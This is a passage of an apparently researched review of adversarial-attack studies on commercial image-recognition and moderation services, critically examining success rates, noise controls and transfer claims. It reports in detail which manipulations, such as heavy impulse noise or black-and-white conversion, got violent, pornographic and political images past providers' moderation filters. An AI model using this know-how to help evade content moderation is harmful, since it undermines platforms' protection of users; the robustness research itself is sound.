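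Li and colleagues compared ordinary image processing with three attacks that change selected pixels. The processing consisted of Gaussian noise, impulse noise, conversion to greyscale, conversion to pure black and white, and added brightness. The three attacks concentrate on one region of the picture. In violent and pornographic pictures this region is the person, located with a public segmentation model. In pictures of politicians it is the face, located with Baidu's face detection service.

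- The "single-pixel" attack, despite its name, changes more and more pixels in that region.
- The local search tries out changes to individual pixels, reads how far each one lowers the detector's score, keeps the most effective and repeats.
- The boundary attack paints over the whole region and then restores as many pixels as it can while the verdict stays "normal".

| Detector | Pictures flagged before alteration | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Single-pixel attack | Local search | Boundary attack |
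|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, violence | 32 | 45% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Baidu, politicians | 45 | 76% | 100% | 96% | 60% | 82% |
| Baidu, pornography | 95 | 2% | 100% | 13% | 34% | 46% |
| Google, violence | 30 | 56% | 100% | 8% | not tested | 75% |
| Google, pornography | 90 | 54% | 100% | 59% | not tested | 78% |
| Alibaba, violence | 67 | 43% | 100% | 49% | 72% | 67% |
| Alibaba, politicians | 49 | 57% | 100% | 86% | 46% | 67% |
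| Alibaba, pornography | 67 | 3% | 100% | 12% | 19% | 36% |
| AWS, politicians | 57 | 45% | 100% | 84% | not tested | not tested |
| AWS, pornography | 84 | 46% | 100% | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| Azure, pornography | 54 | 56% | 100% | 91% | 54% | 80% |

Li and colleagues' headline result is a success rate of about 100% for image processing. Impulse noise reached that rate because they kept raising its density until the verdict changed. Success rates were 88% to 100% for conversion to black and white, 2% to 76% for Gaussian noise, and 0% to 84% for greyscale. The three attacks on selected pixels ranged from 8% to 100%.

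The crude methods did better mainly because they could damage the picture more. The local search altered well under 1% of the pixels in its successful images against Alibaba's pornography detector, while conversion to black and white replaces every colour. Some of the rates also come from few pictures. There were 30 violent pictures for Google, but neither 8% nor 75% of 30 is a whole number, so the exact denominators are uncertain.

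The local search and the boundary attack used the detector's outputs to refine each picture, typically with a few hundred queries. The noise, brightness and colour changes used the outputs only to check whether the result had changed, and most of these changes were easy to see. None of the attacks relied on transfer.

Li and colleagues did include one comparison of the kind transfer tests need. They changed the same number of pixels either on the person or at random positions, and changes to the person got past the pornography detectors much more often. The comparison was worth making because in an earlier trial on Baidu's animal classifier, mild changes at random positions had worked better than mild changes to the animal.

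Li and colleagues also tested filters at all five providers. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its surroundings, cut the success rate of impulse noise from 100% to 8% on AWS's pornography detector and to 7% on Alibaba's. The rate fell only to 90% on Baidu's and stayed at 100% on Azure's. Where impulse noise still succeeded at Azure, Baidu and Google despite filtering, the images contained almost twice as much noise as before. Filtering therefore looks less reliable here than in the 2017 Google test, where Hosseini and colleagues filtered finished images and did not then add more noise.

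### Answers that change without an attack

A service's label for the same image can change over time. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) repeatedly sent the same pictures to Amazon, Google and Microsoft over several months. At one of the three, which they do not name, the top label changed for 16.19% of pictures in a set of 1,650 and for 5.85% in a set of 5,000. A researcher who records the original labels months before testing the adversarial images could mistake such changes for successful attacks. Sending the original and adversarial images on the same day should make this problem much smaller.

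Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, ran a much larger test of common image defects, sending about five million pictures of people to Amazon, Microsoft and Google in May 2021. They applied fifteen kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to each original at five levels of severity. They counted an error whenever the service found a different number of faces than in the uncorrupted picture. The error rate was far below 1% for clean pictures, but for corrupted pictures the lowest average for any combination of service and dataset was 7%.

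Google's service was more robust to noise than the other two, which Dooley and colleagues tentatively attribute to a preprocessing step. If they are right, Google's face detector in 2021 had a protection that the service seems to have lacked in 2017. A noise rate measured in one year can't serve as the control for an experiment from another year.

In a follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) compare a service's answers to noisy pictures with its own answers to the clean ones, to separate the effect of the noise from the service's general accuracy. The same reasoning applies to adversarial images, and this comparison would have removed Microsoft's 42% from the cat test.

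A service may also respond to noise by refusing to answer. In *OODFace* (2024), a benchmark for face recognition, three commercial services identified faces correctly in about 98% to almost 100% of clean pictures. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to 10%, 26% and 49%. Most of the loss came from pictures that the services rejected. They correctly identified about 92% to 99% of those they accepted. A test that counts every failure to return the right answer would treat a rejection like a misidentification, although a customer could easily notice the rejection and ask for another picture.

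### When a changed label is evidence of transfer

Many services change their answers under alterations unrelated to any surrogate. Changed labels are therefore evidence of adversarial transfer only if they occur more often than under noise of the same size. Let A be the success rate of the adversarial images, and N the rate for noisy versions of the same photographs, sent to the same service at about the same time and judged by the same rule. The evidence for transfer is the difference A − N. A 90% success rate is much stronger evidence if noise changes 10% of the labels than if it changes 80%. If noise changes all of them, as the heaviest impulse noise did at Google, no attack of the same size can demonstrate transfer by changing labels.

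The noise has to match the perturbation in more than one respect. Impulse noise changes a few values by a large amount, whereas a perturbation within an L∞ budget changes many values slightly, so two images with the same RMSD can look very different. A fair control for a perturbation that moves every value by 16 would also move every value by 16, but up or down at random. It would have the same L∞ distance and the same RMSD, apart from values too close to 0 or 255 to move that far, but would lack the information from the surrogate's gradient. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* later included random perturbations in its tests.

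*Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020) reports success rates above 90% for a surrogate-based attack on the same four services, but does not compare the attack with noise. The test used 100 ImageNet cat photographs and the same rule for success as Goodman and Wei, and its table of results for unaltered pictures is identical to theirs. Simple transformations had already reached success rates of 98% to 100% at Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, so a rate above 90% at those services does not show that the surrogate helped, unless its perturbations were much smaller than the noise.

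Amazon is the more interesting case because simple transformations reached only 54% there. If Goodman's figure of over 90% also holds for Amazon, the surrogate probably contributed. But the 54% may be an average over several kinds of change, in which case the most effective one did better.

This problem affects targeted attacks less, because random noise does not tend to produce the specific wrong label an attacker chose. The 18% of Clarifai's answers that came close to the target are therefore better evidence of transfer than the 76% that became irrelevant to the image.

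### Visible noise and subtle perturbations

Defenders of transfer attacks can reply that the comparison is unfair. Anyone can see that a photograph is full of black and white specks, while an adversarial perturbation is supposed to escape notice. Several of these papers measure image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSD),

in decibels, and treat values between 20 and 40 as acceptable. At the average density that Hosseini and colleagues needed, impulse noise comes to between 11 and 15 decibels. A perturbation within an L∞ budget of 16 can't fall below 24. Noise that strong does not show what a service would do with a much smaller random change.

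The reply is right about heavy noise, and it is a reason to run the control at the same level of distortion as the attack. It is a weaker defense of the early Clarifai test than of later ones, because the average distortion of the targeted ensemble images is about 18 decibels, which is also below the acceptable range.

A visible change does not always reveal an attack. People have no reason to be suspicious of a black-and-white photograph, yet converting the violent pictures to greyscale got 84% of them past Baidu's detector. Li and colleagues argue that even a badly degraded picture of a politician can serve an attacker's purpose, as long as people still recognise the face.

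## Perturbations aimed at internal features: tests on labelling, detection, moderation and text reading

The 2016 attack on Clarifai pushed its surrogate models' predictions towards or away from ImageNet labels, although Clarifai used its own labels. Two later studies instead targeted internal features, the numbers a network computes before producing its output. If a commercial service computes features similar to those of a public model, a perturbation that disrupts them in the public model should also mislead the service, whatever labels it returns.

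A convolutional network, the usual type of image model at the time, passes a picture through successive layers. Each layer produces a feature map, a set of grids whose values (activations) show how strongly certain patterns occur at each position. Early layers respond to edges and lines, and late ones to parts such as eyes and noses. These layers form the feature extractor, and the final layers turn its output into labels, boxes or verdicts. Developers often take the extractor from a public model and train only new final layers, because this requires less data.

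The two studies make different assumptions about what services have in common with public models. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) assume that the early layers of most vision networks extract similar low-level features. This could be true even if no company had copied a public network. Goodman makes the stronger assumption that the main services took their extractors from common open models such as VGG. One reason for this assumption is that two well-known object detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, both use VGG-16.

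### Flattening a feature map

Lu and colleagues start from websites that run several filters at once. Some advertisers put web addresses into pornographic pictures, for example, so a site may check each upload for nudity and also read any text in it. An attack computed from a classifier's loss is designed to cause errors in classification, not in reading text. Their method, dispersion reduction, looks for the x′ that minimises

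g(Fₖ(x′)), with L∞(x, x′) ≤ 16.

Here Fₖ(x′) is the list of activations that the surrogate produces at layer k, and g is their standard deviation. For n activations aᵢ with average ā,

g(a) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) ).

The attack repeats four steps:

1. Run the image through the surrogate up to layer k and compute the standard deviation.
2. Compute how the standard deviation responds to each pixel value.
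3. Change the pixel values in the direction that lowers it.
4. Clip every value to within 16 of the original.

The formula contains no correct or target label, so the attacker doesn't need the service's label list or even a label for the photograph. For example, if a layer's activations are 0, 0, 2 and 10, their standard deviation is about 4.8, and the 10 marks a strong response to some pattern. If the attack changes them to 2, 2, 3 and 5, the average is still 3, but the standard deviation falls to 1.4 and the response stands out much less. Lu and colleagues compare this to lowering a photograph's contrast until nobody can make out the objects.

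They also give a mathematical argument, based on a simplified network in which the score of the correct class c is a weighted sum of the activations, y_c = w_c · a. Moving the activations a small distance α in the direction that lowers their standard deviation changes this score by about

Δy_c = −α · Cov(w_c, a) / g(a).

(The formula in the paper has a different constant factor, which doesn't affect the sign.) In a correctly classified image, large weights tend to coincide with large activations, so the covariance is positive and the score falls. The same reasoning applies to any score that is high because the network has detected a pattern, whether the score is for a label, a box or a letter.

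Lowering the correct class's score does not necessarily produce a wrong label, because the other scores change too. Suppose the scores for "owl" and "cup" equal two activations, 4 and 0. Flattening the activations to 3 and 1 narrows the gap, but "owl" still has the higher score. The argument fits systems with a confidence threshold better, since a lower score can be enough to remove an object from the output. Lu and colleagues show examples from public detectors in which objects vanish this way.

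Lu and colleagues chose a middle layer of each surrogate because, in experiments, attacks on middle layers did the most damage to other models. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), compares three depths on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The middle layer did the most damage in five of eight comparisons, but with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the deepest layer did more damage to both object detectors.

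Flattening the activations may not be essential. Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol (2021) did the opposite in *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, trying to double the standard deviation of a middle layer. With the same budget of 16, this damaged public models more than dispersion reduction did in most of their tests, though sometimes only marginally. This weakens the explanation that dispersion reduction works by making images "featureless", as Lu and colleagues put it. A simpler explanation for both results is that the later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, and whether these are too flat or too extreme matters less.

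### Results on public detectors

Before testing Google's service, Lu and colleagues tested five public object detectors on 1,000 photographs from each of two collections, COCO and VOC. They report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, averaged over all object classes.

Average mAP was 12.8 under dispersion reduction and 16.7 under the best competing attack. However, the competitor's figure averages runs of 20 small steps with runs of 100 larger ones, while dispersion reduction always took 100 steps. Averaging only the competitor's 100-step runs gives 14.7, which cuts dispersion reduction's advantage from 3.9 points to 1.9.

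### Four functions of Google Cloud Vision

For the Google test, Lu and colleagues drew 100 images at random from each dataset and explain that query fees ruled out a larger test. They used each function's answers to the original images as the standard for judging its answers to the altered ones:

- For labels, they used ImageNet photographs and measured how often the top label stayed the same.
- For objects, they again used ImageNet photographs and measured mAP. A box had to overlap the original one closely enough that the shared area was at least half of the two boxes' combined area.
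- For SafeSearch, Google's moderation function, they used pornographic pictures and measured how many Google still rated "likely" or "very likely" to be adult content.
- For text, they used photographs containing writing. They measured average precision for the boxes around the text, with the same overlap rule, and the share of words that Google read correctly, ignoring capitals.

They compared dispersion reduction with two attacks that use a classifier's loss. MI-FGSM carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, which keeps the search from changing direction too easily. DIM does the same and also randomly transforms the image during the search, so that the perturbation fits the surrogate less closely. All three attacks used one surrogate at a time and an L∞ budget of 16. Lower numbers in the table mean a stronger attack.

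| Measure | MI-FGSM, VGG-16 | DIM, VGG-16 | Dispersion reduction, VGG-16 | MI-FGSM, ResNet-152 | DIM, ResNet-152 | Dispersion reduction, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: top label unchanged | 41% | 39% | 23% | 37% | 49% | 25% |
| Objects: mAP | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| SafeSearch: still flagged | 62% | 57% | 35% | 61% | 60% | 31% |
| Text: box precision | 38.2 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 40.4 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
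| Text: words read correctly | 15.9% | 16.1% | 4.1% | 17.4% | 15.1% | 9.5% |

By this standard, the unaltered images score 100 on every measure. The "baseline" row in the original table, with 82.5% for labels and 76.1% for words, shows the best published results of other models, which Lu and colleagues include for reference, not Google's performance before the attack.

Dispersion reduction was the strongest attack in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was disrupting text boxes with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, where DIM was slightly better. Dispersion reduction's lead is clearest on SafeSearch. With VGG-16, Google still flagged 35 of 100 pictures after dispersion reduction and 57 after DIM, and the 95% intervals for these rates (26% to 45% and 47% to 66%) don't overlap. However, MI-FGSM and DIM ran for only 20 steps. On the public detectors, the longer runs lowered the average mAP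 from 27.1 to 18.5 for MI-FGSM and from 20.6 to 16.6 for DIM. Part of dispersion reduction's lead on Google may therefore come from running the other two attacks for too few steps.

The SafeSearch results also go furthest beyond the 2016 test. Goodman considers transfer attacks limited because few open models recognise pornography and violence, and an attacker would want such models as surrogates. Lu and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and about two thirds of the pornographic pictures got past Google's filter. This figure may be somewhat too high, because it isn't clear whether they excluded pictures that Google had not flagged before they were altered. In a test by Li and colleagues, Google's filter clearly flagged only 90 of 100 unaltered pornographic pictures.

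The attack was meant to let one picture evade several filters at once, but the test doesn't show that it can. Lu and colleagues sent the pornographic pictures to SafeSearch and the pictures containing writing to the text reader. They used the ImageNet photographs to test both labelling and object detection, but don't report how many fooled both.

### Changed answers that are still correct

Using Google's own answers as the standard avoids translating between ImageNet labels and Google's. It also means that the label test counts changes in the top-1 label, and a changed label is not always wrong. In the 2020 published version of the paper, Lu and colleagues print one example for each function. Google labelled a photograph "barn owl" at 99%, and the altered version "vertebrate", also at 99%. In the object detection example, "turtle" at 84% became "animal" at 77%.

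Both new answers are correct but less specific. The attack still did some damage, because someone searching an archive for owls would miss the picture, though someone searching for animals might not notice any difference. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the 77 changed labels were still correct but more general, so the share that became wrong could be well below 77%.

The text measure has a similar weakness, because it counts a word as unread even if only one character is wrong. In the printed example, Google read "STOP", "HAWMER" and "TIME" before the attack and "STO)", "HAWWER" and "TWC" after it. A person could still guess the first word. "HAWMER" is probably a misreading of "hammer", but it counts as correct because Google gave it for the unaltered picture. The strict rule does suit one of the uses Lu and colleagues have in mind, since a filter that searches for an exact web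 address would fail on such errors.

Image size is another possible cause of errors. The paper gives 224 × 224 pixels as the output size for images made with VGG-16 and ResNet-152, but doesn't state whether the originals were also that size when Google produced its reference answers. If the originals were larger, shrinking alone would have made some of the writing illegible. This would affect all three attacks alike, so the comparison between them would still be valid, but the drop from 100% to 4.1% would overstate the perturbation's effect.

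Lu and colleagues report no random-noise control at Google. MI-FGSM and DIM partly serve as one, because they had the same L∞ budget and changed fewer of Google's answers. A perturbation's direction therefore seems to matter as well as its size.

### A surrogate trained on the service's labels

Goodman, who worked at Baidu's security laboratory X-Lab, kept a label in the attack and added a feature term. The attack, which Goodman calls FFL-PGD, takes repeated steps that increase

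L = maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ(x′) − Zᵧ(x′) + β · ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂.

Zᵢ is the surrogate's logit for label i, and y is the correct label, so the first two terms give the lead of the strongest wrong label over the correct one. F is the output of the last convolutional layer, and the final term is the distance between the activations for the altered image and those for the original, weighted by β = 0.1. (Goodman also sets a lower limit of −200 on the label part, which would matter only if the correct label led by more than 200.)

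The label part requires a surrogate that uses the service's labels. Goodman took a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had the service label a set of images, and trained only the last layer on those labels. The adversarial images came from the same set. Goodman counts two queries per image, presumably one for the training label and one for the finished adversarial image.

Papernot and colleagues also trained a surrogate on a service's answers, but they trained the whole network. Goodman's procedure keeps the extractor fixed, so training on the service's labels doesn't change the surrogate's features. The feature term doesn't involve the last layer. If this term makes the attack transfer better, it must be because the service's features already resembled those of ResNet-152.

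The resemblance would also have to extend much deeper into the network than it does for dispersion reduction. Goodman attacks the last convolutional layer because it represents the most meaningful features, such as a cat's eyes and nose. Haleta and colleagues found that attacking deeper layers worked better against the surrogate itself, but that transfer to other networks peaked at the middle layers, which they attribute to deep features being specific to each architecture. Attacking the last layer makes most sense if the service uses a public extractor or a lightly retrained copy. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, a follow-up paper by Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020), describes the objective as keeping low-level features close to the original while pushing high-level ones away, but the loss in Goodman's earlier paper has no term for low-level features.

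### The claim of over 90%

As in the tests of simple transformations, Goodman sent 100 altered cat photographs to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai and counted an "escape" whenever the top label was not "cat". The success rate is given as "over 90%" in the paper's abstract but "almost 90%" in its conclusion. Goodman had already given the higher figure in a talk at the DEF CON China security conference in May 2019. The individual rates appear only in a chart, and the follow-up paper repeats the claim without new measurements.

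The rate depends on the errors that each service made before the attack. Let e be the share of unaltered cats without the label "cat", and R the share of altered ones without it. If every image that the service mislabelled before the attack remains mislabelled, the attack's success rate among the cats that it had labelled correctly is

s = (R − e) / (1 − e).

The table applies this formula to a rate of exactly 90% at every service, since Goodman doesn't state the rates individually.

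| Service | Cats labelled correctly before the attack | Newly mislabelled cats needed for R = 90% | Success rate among correctly labelled cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 | 89 | 89.9% |
| Google | 97 | 87 | 89.7% |
| Microsoft | 58 | 48 | 82.8% |
| Clarifai | 97 | 87 | 89.7% |

At Microsoft, up to 42 of the 90 escapes would have happened without an attack, so at least 48 were new errors. The number may be higher because an altered image could by chance receive the label "cat" when its original did not, and each such case would mean one more new error among the 90.

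The correction barely changes the results for the other three services, and even at Microsoft the attack would have succeeded on most of the cats that the service labelled correctly before the attack. The correction matters more for weaker attacks. An attack that succeeded on half of the correctly labelled cats at each service would have an escape rate of 71% at Microsoft and about 51% at Amazon. Comparing the services by escape rate would therefore make Microsoft's look more vulnerable than it is.

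Microsoft's results are also odd, since its service labelled 98 of 100 other animals correctly but only 58 of 100 cats. Goodman doesn't list the labels it gave to the other 42. The rule for success may explain the gap, because a top label such as "animal" could count as correct for the other animals but not for cats. If so, some unaltered cat images were marked wrong despite having true but general labels, like Google's "vertebrate", and the same may be true of some of the escapes after the attack.

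The size of the perturbations is uncertain as well. Goodman varied the size of each step from 1 to 8 but doesn't give the number of steps or a limit on the total change. The images stayed above a PSNR of 20 decibels, which allows an RMSD of up to 25.5, considerably more than is possible within the budget of 16 in the Google test. At the same step size, FFL-PGD had a higher escape rate than an otherwise similar attack without the feature term, but its images also had a lower PSNR. The feature term therefore made the images more distorted by this measure, and part of its benefit may come from the added distortion. (By another measure, structural similarity, the FFL-PGD images were closer to the originals.)

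Goodman also reran the ensemble attack of Liu and colleagues on the four services, with five public networks as surrogates. The table for this rerun contains only image quality and no success rates, so it can't show whether attacking features works better than combining surrogates. The PSNR rises from 26.53 decibels after 10 iterations to 42.49 after 200. Goodman infers that the images transfer less well after many iterations because they fit the surrogates too closely. That is plausible, but the perturbations also shrank from an RMSD of about 12 to about 1.9, which would weaken transfer in any case.

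### Do the services use public extractors?

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Goodman observed the architecture of any commercial service. They inferred a resemblance from the success of their attacks, but that success could have other explanations. A service could train its own extractor on its own photographs and still learn similar edge and texture detectors. It could also simply be sensitive to many kinds of disturbance, as the noise tests on the same providers' services suggest.

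Comparing the surrogates doesn't identify Google's extractor either. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 and on ResNet-152 had similar effects on three of the four functions, and VGG-16 was better against text. This pattern isn't evidence that Google's models resembled neither network in particular, because in Lu and colleagues' tests on public models, a surrogate didn't work much better when its design was close to the target's. On COCO, they attacked a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 extractor. Perturbations from ResNet-152, a related design, lowered its mAP to 2.3, and those from VGG-16 lowered it to 2.5. A successful attack therefore reveals very little about what the service runs.

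This result favours the weaker assumption, that different networks learn similar features, over the assumption that services copied public extractors. But even the weaker assumption doesn't always hold. Haleta and colleagues cite work by Barni and colleagues in which attacks transferred poorly between image-forensics networks, which look for traces of editing, especially when both the architecture and the training data differed. Haleta and colleagues explain that a fairly shallow network trained from scratch on a specialised task learns features that suit only that task and its data. A moderation service could in principle use such a model, although there is no sign in the SafeSearch results that Google's was protected in this way.

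The two studies use different methods but are not fully independent evidence, because the first version of the dispersion reduction paper also came partly from Baidu X-Lab. Lu and colleagues' study is more informative because it fixes the budget and reports a number for every attack and function. Stronger evidence for shared extractors would require a service whose provider disclosed the underlying network, so that researchers could compare surrogates that use the same extractor with surrogates that don't.

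## A systematic study of four providers in 2022

Earlier transfer tests each tried only a few surrogates and attacks, so it is hard to tell which of those choices mattered. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues varied these choices systematically. They made adversarial images in 180 ways and sent them to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition (AWS), Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They also defined a scoring rule meant to handle the mismatch between ImageNet classes and the services' own labels.

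### The 180 combinations

To test object labeling, Mao and colleagues took 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. To test gender classification, they took 100 male and 100 female faces from Adience, a public collection, and sent the adversarial versions to only three services because Google doesn't offer this function. Within each task, every combination starts from the same 200 originals, which gives 36,000 adversarial images.

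They trained the surrogates themselves, on about 500 pictures from each of the ten classes or on 10,000 Adience faces, and varied four things:

- the architecture (ResNet, VGG-16 or Inception V3);
- the depth, with ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers;
- pretraining, meaning that the network either started from scratch or had already learned from the whole of ImageNet;
- the training data, which were the plain pictures, the pictures plus randomly rotated, flipped and recoloured versions (augmentation), or the pictures plus adversarial versions of them (adversarial training).

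Nine attacks on each ResNet give 3 × 2 × 3 × 9 = 162 combinations. The other 18 are presumably the same nine attacks on one VGG-16 and one Inception V3.

Five of the attacks follow the sign of the gradient. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method, and PGD takes ten smaller steps instead. RFGSM adds a random change before its single step. Step-LLC moves towards the label c* that the surrogate considers least likely,

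x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, c*)),

and LLC is its iterative version. (The paper prints the signs in the FGSM and Step-LLC formulas the wrong way round.) Another three, BLB, CW2 and DeepFool, search for a very small perturbation that still fools the surrogate. The ninth, UAP, adds up DeepFool perturbations from many pictures into a single one that should work on any picture.

The perturbation budget ε was 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, well above the 16 that Lu and colleagues allowed against Google. Mao and colleagues concede that mild noise patterns are noticeable at this size and call their experiments a "stress test".

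### When an answer counts as an error or a match

Write P for a service's answer to one image, a set of pairs (l, s) in which l is a label and s its score. For each ImageNet class c and each service, M_c is the set of labels that count as equivalent to c, and σ is a confidence threshold. Then

c matches P if P contains a pair (l, s) with s > σ and l ∈ M_c.

Let c_o be the photograph's original class and c_t the class that the surrogate assigns to the altered version. The altered image counts as misclassified if c_o does not match P, and as matched if c_t matches P. The misclassification rate is the share of all images sent that are misclassified, and the matching rate is the share that are matched.

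To build the map M_c, Mao and colleagues read every answer a service gave for the original photographs of a class and picked out the relevant labels by hand. Their slides for a 2022 talk show parts of two entries. The entry for "engine" includes "Motor", "Motorcycle", "Van" and "Car", and the entry for "baseball" includes "Baseball Glove", "Team Sport" and "Athlete".

With these entries, an image can be matched without being misclassified. Suppose the surrogate classifies an altered baseball photograph as an engine, and a service with a 50% threshold returns "Team Sport" at 80% and "Car" at 60%. The image is matched because "Car" belongs to the entry for "engine", but it is not misclassified because "Team Sport" belongs to the entry for "baseball". If the service had returned only "Car", the image would have been both matched and misclassified, and if it had returned only "Furniture", the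 image would have been misclassified but not matched.

The misclassification rule is strict because every equivalent label has to disappear or fall below the threshold. Changing a baseball photograph's top label from "Baseball" to "Athlete" would count as a success under a top-1 rule, but not under this one. The matching rule is looser than its name suggests, because the target is whatever class the surrogate assigns, even when the attack aimed at no specific class. A high matching rate therefore means that the service often repeats the surrogate's mistake, and an attacker who wants a specific label may do worse.

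### Bias in the map and the thresholds

According to an appendix, if the map M_c leaves out acceptable labels, the measured misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate too low. If M_c contains labels that are too general, the misclassification rate is too low and the matching rate too high. Mao and colleagues believe that they missed very few acceptable labels, but they did find some that were too general, such as "sports" for baseball. They consider these harmless because the matching rates were small and most of the misclassification rates were significant.

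That defence works for misclassification but not for matching. A map that is too wide hides misclassifications, so their true rate would be higher than reported. But it inflates the matching rate by counting accidental matches, which could explain a larger share of a small rate. A photograph of a street scene might get the label "Car" without any attack, and the study reports no matching rate for unaltered pictures.

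A single map can also contain both faults. It comes only from the labels a service gives the original images, so it lacks any correct label that the service first gives after an image is altered. In the test by Lu and colleagues, for example, Google replaced "barn owl" with "vertebrate". This study would also count such an answer as an error.

To choose the thresholds, Mao and colleagues measured each service's accuracy on the unaltered photographs at different values of σ. They wanted to remove as many low-scoring labels as possible without losing much accuracy, and settled on 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. The threshold may have removed nothing at Google. *LFAA* (2023), which describes a later attack on the same service, reports that Google returns at most ten labels, all with scores of at least 50%. Amazon's default cut-off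 of 55% would also make the threshold redundant, unless the researchers changed it.

According to the appendix, customers who filter labels would choose similar thresholds, and the choice affects only comparisons between services. The second claim is mostly right, since the same threshold applies to all attacks on one service. But with a higher threshold, more drops in confidence count as errors, which can change how large the gap between two attacks appears.

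### Average rates at the four services

The table gives the average over all 162 ResNet combinations. An attacker who picked one of them at random could expect these rates.

| Service | Misclassification rate, objects | Matching rate, objects | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
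| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

At Alibaba the matching rate is higher than the misclassification rate, so at least 3.3% of the images, a third of all matches, must have been matched without being misclassified. For these images, the service returned both a correct label and a label for the surrogate's wrong class. Someone searching an archive would still find the picture under its correct label, but it would also appear in searches for the wrong one.

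Gender classification needs no map, because there are only two answers and the researchers took the one with the higher confidence. The rates are low here too, which makes it less likely that generous maps alone explain the low object rates, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Mao and colleagues emphasise that all these averages are significantly above zero, and conclude that providers should take transfer attacks seriously because "even inexperienced attackers" succeed more than 20% of the time at very little cost. Only Google's rate exceeds 20%. Zero is also the wrong baseline, because the services make mistakes on unaltered pictures too. The paper charts their accuracy on these pictures but doesn't subtract the errors from the results. This may matter little for Google, but existing errors of a few per cent would make up a large part of the rates reported for AWS and Alibaba.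 Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoid the problem in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) by counting a transfer only if both surrogate and target classified the original correctly.

The standard errors for the object rates are 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, but they measure only the variation between combinations. Every combination used the same 200 photographs, so other photographs or classes could shift the averages by much more.

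For similar reasons, Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the services by these numbers, which depend on ten classes and a separate hand-made map for each provider. They still rank the services themselves, with a p-value for each step, and refer to different levels of robustness in their conclusion. Their warning is a better guide than their ranking, because the order changes with the measure even within the study. Baidu has the lowest matching rate and nearly the highest misclassification rate, and Alibaba does better than Baidu with men's faces but worse with women's.

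### One step against many

To separate the effects of the different choices, Mao and colleagues fitted linear regressions, in which the predicted rate is a sum:

rate = (value for the service) + (effect of the attack) + (effects of pretraining and training data).

Each attack's effect is its difference from UAP, the baseline. Google's value is 23.5% and FGSM adds 7.3 points, so the prediction for FGSM against Google, using a surrogate trained from scratch on plain pictures, is 30.8%.

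| Attack | Method | Effect on misclassification (points) | Effect on matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | one step | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| FGSM | one step | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| PGD | ten steps | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| LLC | several steps | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| RFGSM | random change, then one step | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| CW2 | small perturbation | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| BLB | small perturbation | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepFool | small perturbation | −5.0 | +1.5 |

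The choice of attack matters far more than how the surrogate was trained. The services alone explain 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding pretraining and training data raises this to 65.6%, and adding the attacks raises it to 89.9%. For matching rates, the corresponding figures are 38.2%, 43.0% and 58.7%.

The model is a rough one. For DeepFool at Alibaba with a pretrained surrogate, it predicts a misclassification rate of −0.1%. Mao and colleagues themselves advise reading the coefficients as the direction and approximate size of an effect. (One of their regressions, which adds surrogate depth, prints quite different values for the services and for pretraining. In a balanced design that shouldn't happen, and the next regression, which also includes depth, returns to the earlier values, so a misprint seems likely.)

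FGSM also beat PGD on faces, even though PGD uses the gradient ten times and is the stronger attack on the surrogate itself. FGSM raised the rate by 9.2 points for women and 7.0 for men, compared with 5.6 and 4.7 for PGD. Mao and colleagues infer that attacks using more information about the surrogate fit it too closely, and that the gradient at the original photograph probably transfers best.

The table supports this only in part. On object matching, Step-LLC beats its iterative version by 1.8 points, but FGSM and PGD are practically equal. RFGSM also takes only one gradient step, yet it causes no more misclassification than PGD. The three attacks at the bottom differ from the rest in a simpler way, since they are designed to change the picture as little as possible.

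### The size of the perturbation

Mao and colleagues examined size with two measures, the L∞ distance and the L2 norm,

‖δ‖₂ = √( Σᵢ δᵢ² ) = √N · RMSD.

For pictures of the same dimensions, the L2 norm and the RMSD are therefore equivalent measures. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε, so its L2 norm is close to the largest that the budget permits. PGD also changes some values by the full ε, but its steps can partly cancel at other pixels, leaving many values short of the limit.

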